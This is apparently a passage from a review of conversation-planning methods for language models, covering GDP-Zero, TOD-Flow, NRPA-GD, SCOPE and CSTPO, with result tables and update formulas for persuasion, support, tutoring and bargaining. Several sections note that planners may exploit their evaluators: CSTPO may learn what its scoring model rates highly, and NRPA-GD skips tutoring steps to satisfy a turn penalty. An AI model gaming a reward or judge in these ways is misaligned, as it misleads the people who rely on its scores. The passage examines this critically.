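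The judge had clear weaknesses. When it was shown two identical replies, it chose the first 95% of the time, so the researchers shuffled the order of the replies. It also chose plain ChatGPT over the human persuaders in 89% of cases, and planning hardly changed that figure.

Better evidence comes from crowdworkers who talked to the chatbots themselves. They rated GDP-Zero 4.30 out of 5 for increasing their intention to donate, compared with 3.77 for ChatGPT, and found it more natural and less manipulative. Their average probability of donating was 0.79 with GDP-Zero and 0.73 with ChatGPT, but with only 40 and 35 people in the two groups, chance could easily explain that difference. Another 105 respondents across the study dropped out or failed the checks. If the wait of about 35 seconds per reply drove some of them away, those who remained may have been unusually patient.

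As expected from its design, GDP-Zero proposed a donation less often than ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often in the next five. However, Yu and colleagues didn't compare this order with that of human persuaders. Their counts of acts in the human corpus suggest that people used a different mix of appeals. People appealed to the charity's credibility 779 times, to logic 325 times and to emotion 237 times, while GDP-Zero mostly balanced logic and emotion. This comparison is rough because the human counts come from labelled transcripts and GDP-Zero's come from its plans.

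Yu and colleagues might not see such a difference as a fault. They argue that human persuaders disagree about strategy and may not choose well, so a planner that copied them could repeat their mistakes.

### Learning what may come next

Sohn, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *TOD-Flow*, used what had already happened in a conversation to plan the next act, instead of simulating future turns. Their method learns from labelled dialogues which acts are possible, advisable or ruled out at each point. For example, a system *can* take a payment only after the user has confirmed it, *should* give the address when asked for it, and *should not* say goodbye when the user has just asked a question.

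The software represents the past as a list of the acts and database results so far. For each act, it looks for a "should" condition after which the act nearly always occurs. It learns "can" and "should not" together, as a filter that lets through the acts people performed and blocks those they didn't. The score has to include blocking, because otherwise a filter that let everything through would score perfectly.

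To use these rules, the software has a language model predict the next set of acts ten times. It adds the advisable acts to each prediction, removes the forbidden ones, and keeps the prediction with the most acts left. The table shows F1 for the system's next acts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | SGD: alone | SGD: with TOD-Flow | MultiWOZ: alone | MultiWOZ: with TOD-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
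| FLAN-T5 | 49.9 | 83.1 | 21.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.8 | 89.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |

TOD-Flow's gains are larger on SGD, a corpus of conversations simulated from a designed scheme, where it can partly recover the rules that produced the data. MultiWOZ contains conversations between people, so the smaller gains there are better evidence about the order of human conversation.

TOD-Flow's rules also improved complete replies slightly. Using them to choose among five candidate replies from systems already trained on MultiWOZ raised the share of successful dialogues by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. In one conversation, the visitor said they weren't ready to book. The original system replied with an address, a postcode and a telephone number. With the rules, it asked whether the visitor needed anything else, which was closer to the human operator's reply.

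This method is closer to human order than GDP-Zero because its rules come from what speakers did. It also uses more of the conversation's history than a transition matrix, which uses only the latest act, but its list of past acts doesn't record their order or how often each occurred. It needs labelled dialogues, and Sohn and colleagues had to learn separate rules for each combination of tasks, such as booking a hotel and a train.

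### Faster and deeper search

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, also had a language model play both speakers, but their planner, NRPA-GD, rehearses each conversation to its end. It keeps the best sequence of acts found so far and makes those acts more likely in the next rehearsal. If $P(a)$ is the current probability of act $a$ and $\alpha$ the size of the step, each appearance of $a$ in the best sequence changes the weights by

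$$w_a \leftarrow w_a + \alpha\,(1 - P(a)), \qquad w_b \leftarrow w_b - \alpha\,P(b) \ \text{ for every other act } b.$$

With two equally likely acts and $\alpha = 1$, one update raises the winning act's probability from 50% to 73%. A second level of search repeats this process several times and learns from the best results.

These formulas give each act one weight for the entire conversation. The weights can make the planner ask more questions and give less advice, but they can't make it ask questions before giving advice. That order appears only if the best simulated conversation the planner finds happens to follow it.

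The table shows how often a language model judged each planner's replies better than ChatGPT's, and how long planning took.

| Planner | Donations: preferred | Donations: time | Emotional support: preferred | Emotional support: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero | 59% | 636 s | 52% | 431 s |
| NRPA-GD, one level | 69% | 239 s | 63% | 287 s |
| NRPA-GD, two levels | 77% | 1,039 s | 75% | 1,033 s |

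One level of NRPA-GD beats GDP-Zero in less time. A second level improves the results further, but it takes about 17 minutes, which is too slow for live conversation. Deeper search also does not always help. In *UP-NRPA* (2026), which adds a portrait of the user to the same method, three annotators found no significant benefit from the second level in emotional support.

Simulating future turns is slow mainly because the language model has to generate their text. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) avoids this by representing a conversation as a path through a space of meanings. A small model learns from recorded conversations how these paths usually continue and which points on them earn rewards. A tree search then runs in that space without calling the language model again, and it earned higher rewards than the other methods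 tested at several planning budgets.

A planner may outperform plain prompting because of its extra computation or its list of acts, rather than because it looks ahead. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) tested the effect of looking ahead more directly. Its system asks questions to find out what a user wants before committing to an answer, and scores each question by how much it should reduce the system's uncertainty. A version that chose the most informative question one step at a time did worse than the full planner, as did a version that searched several steps ahead without measuring uncertainty. Looking ahead and measuring uncertainty therefore both contributed to the full planner's performance.

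### Planning in training

A learned planner explores possible conversations during training, so it can reply quickly afterwards. An early example, Dialogue Action Tokens, uses the language model's internal representation of the conversation to produce a few artificial tokens that guide the next reply. The Gradient reports that the method outscored GPT-4 on Sotopia, the test of social situations.

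*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CSTPO, a stronger planner trained on Qwen3-14B. For each turn, the model writes a strategy label and then an utterance. It is trained in conversations with Cog-Sim, a simulated user whose beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions change during the conversation.

When a conversation goes well, the training has to work out whether the strategy or the wording deserves the credit. Let $V(s)$ be the expected outcome before the model chooses, $U(s,k)$ the expected outcome after it chooses strategy $k$, and $Q(s,k,u)$ the expected outcome once it has also chosen utterance $u$. Then

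$$Q(s,k,u) - V(s) = \underbrace{U(s,k) - V(s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{Q(s,k,u) - U(s,k)}_{\text{realization}}.$$

The software estimates these terms by returning to the same point in a conversation and trying two strategies with two wordings each. Suppose the expected outcome is 0.5, and asking leads to 0.8 with one wording and 0.6 with another. Asking averages 0.7, so choosing it earns 0.2. If $U$ is also 0.7, the first wording earns another 0.1. Each step of training starts from ten conversations and, in emotional support, can add 120 alternative endings.

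The scores below run from 0 to 1. They measure emotional improvement and a feasible plan, donations, and the buyer's bargain.

| Model | Emotional support | Donations | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no planner | 0.601 | 0.450 | 0.484 |
| GPT-5.5, best planner for each task | 0.632 | 0.450 | 0.489 |
| Qwen3-14B, no planner | 0.539 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3-14B, after imitation | 0.582 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
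| Qwen3-14B, CSTPO | 0.624 | 0.460 | 0.491 |

With CSTPO, a small model performs as well as GPT-5.5. Much of the gain comes from the imitation stage, in which half the examples were GPT-5.5 conversations. The rest comes from practice, where estimating the two kinds of credit separately seems to matter. When Ma and colleagues used a single estimate for both, the model did worse on all three tasks than it had after imitation alone.

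The first two rows are less encouraging for planning in general. Ma and colleagues tried six planning methods with GPT-5.5, and the planner scored higher than the plain model in only four of 18 comparisons. These methods choose a strategy by prompting or with a small trained model. None runs a tree search like GDP-Zero's, so deeper search might still help. But a planner that improved ChatGPT in 2023 may add little to a model that already chooses its acts well.

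### Success is not likeness

None of these scores measures whether a conversation runs in a human order, and a planner can score well without following one. On a tutoring task where students learn to translate, NRPA-GD succeeded in 100% of dialogues after an average of 1.03 turns, compared with 69% and 3.89 turns for ChatGPT without planning. A human tutor would rarely finish after one remark. The planner's reward falls slightly with every turn, which favors skipping the hints and checks that make up most tutoring.

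In bargaining, adding the second level of search shortened the negotiations from 3.11 turns to 2.61, but the buyer's share of the possible saving fell from 64% to 52%. The penalty may also explain this result.

CSTPO training also changed the mix of strategies. In emotional support, the share of softening strategies, such as comforting, rose from 43% to 54%. In bargaining, the share of probing strategies rose from 14% to 20%. Both changes seem to fit a counsellor or buyer who explores first. However, the earlier mix came partly from human dialogues, and Ma and colleagues didn't measure whether training moved it closer to the mix people use or further away.

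### Practising with the wrong partner

When a planner rehearses with a simulated person, the simulation's mistakes distort its estimates, and choosing the act with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose every act leads to a value of 0.5, but each simulated estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.1 with equal chance. With two acts, the higher estimate averages 0.55, and with seven, the highest averages almost 0.60, even though no act is better than the others. More rehearsals can average out random errors like these, but they can't correct a consistent error, such as a simulated client who always accepts advice.

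Simulated users tend to be too easy. In the study of airline and shop customers, Zhou and colleagues also found that simulated customers inflated agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback. The simulated student in NRPA-GD's tutoring task was probably easy to satisfy too. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, NRPA-GD succeeded every time, in an average of 1.08 turns, although the same model couldn't complete the emotional support task.

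Suh and colleagues trained assistants on whole simulated conversations, as CSTPO does, but without a search through dialogue acts. Training against a role-playing model raised one assistant's score with that same partner from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but the assistant did no better with people than before. With a simulator trained on real users' turns, it scored 72.9, while the assistant that had trained with that simulator scored 82.5. In a similar comparison, the gap widened as conversations got longer, which is where planning should be most useful.

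Cog-Sim is meant to provide a better simulated partner. Its users respond more strongly to better arguments and offers, and a language model judged them more natural than three prompted alternatives, but neither result compares them with real users. The same DeepSeek model ran the simulated users and scored the final conversations, so CSTPO could have learned to produce responses that model scores highly. Five graduate students who compared the conversations without knowing which system had produced them gave some independent support. They significantly preferred CSTPO to GPT-5.5 methods in 13 of 27 comparisons, mostly for understanding the problem, comforting and persuading. But those conversations were also with simulated users, and Ma and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

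*DiPS* (2026) tested its system with people. An operator has to persuade residents to evacuate, and the system selects a dialogue policy for each resident. Human participants each played a resident and talked to the DiPS operator and two simpler ones. Overall, they agreed to leave about as often as the simulated residents had, and DiPS did best across the two groups. Results for individual characters differed considerably between simulation and people. The simpler operators easily persuaded two characters, Bob and Mary, in simulation, but DiPS was substantially more successful when people played them, so a developer relying on the simulation would have chosen the wrong operator for both.
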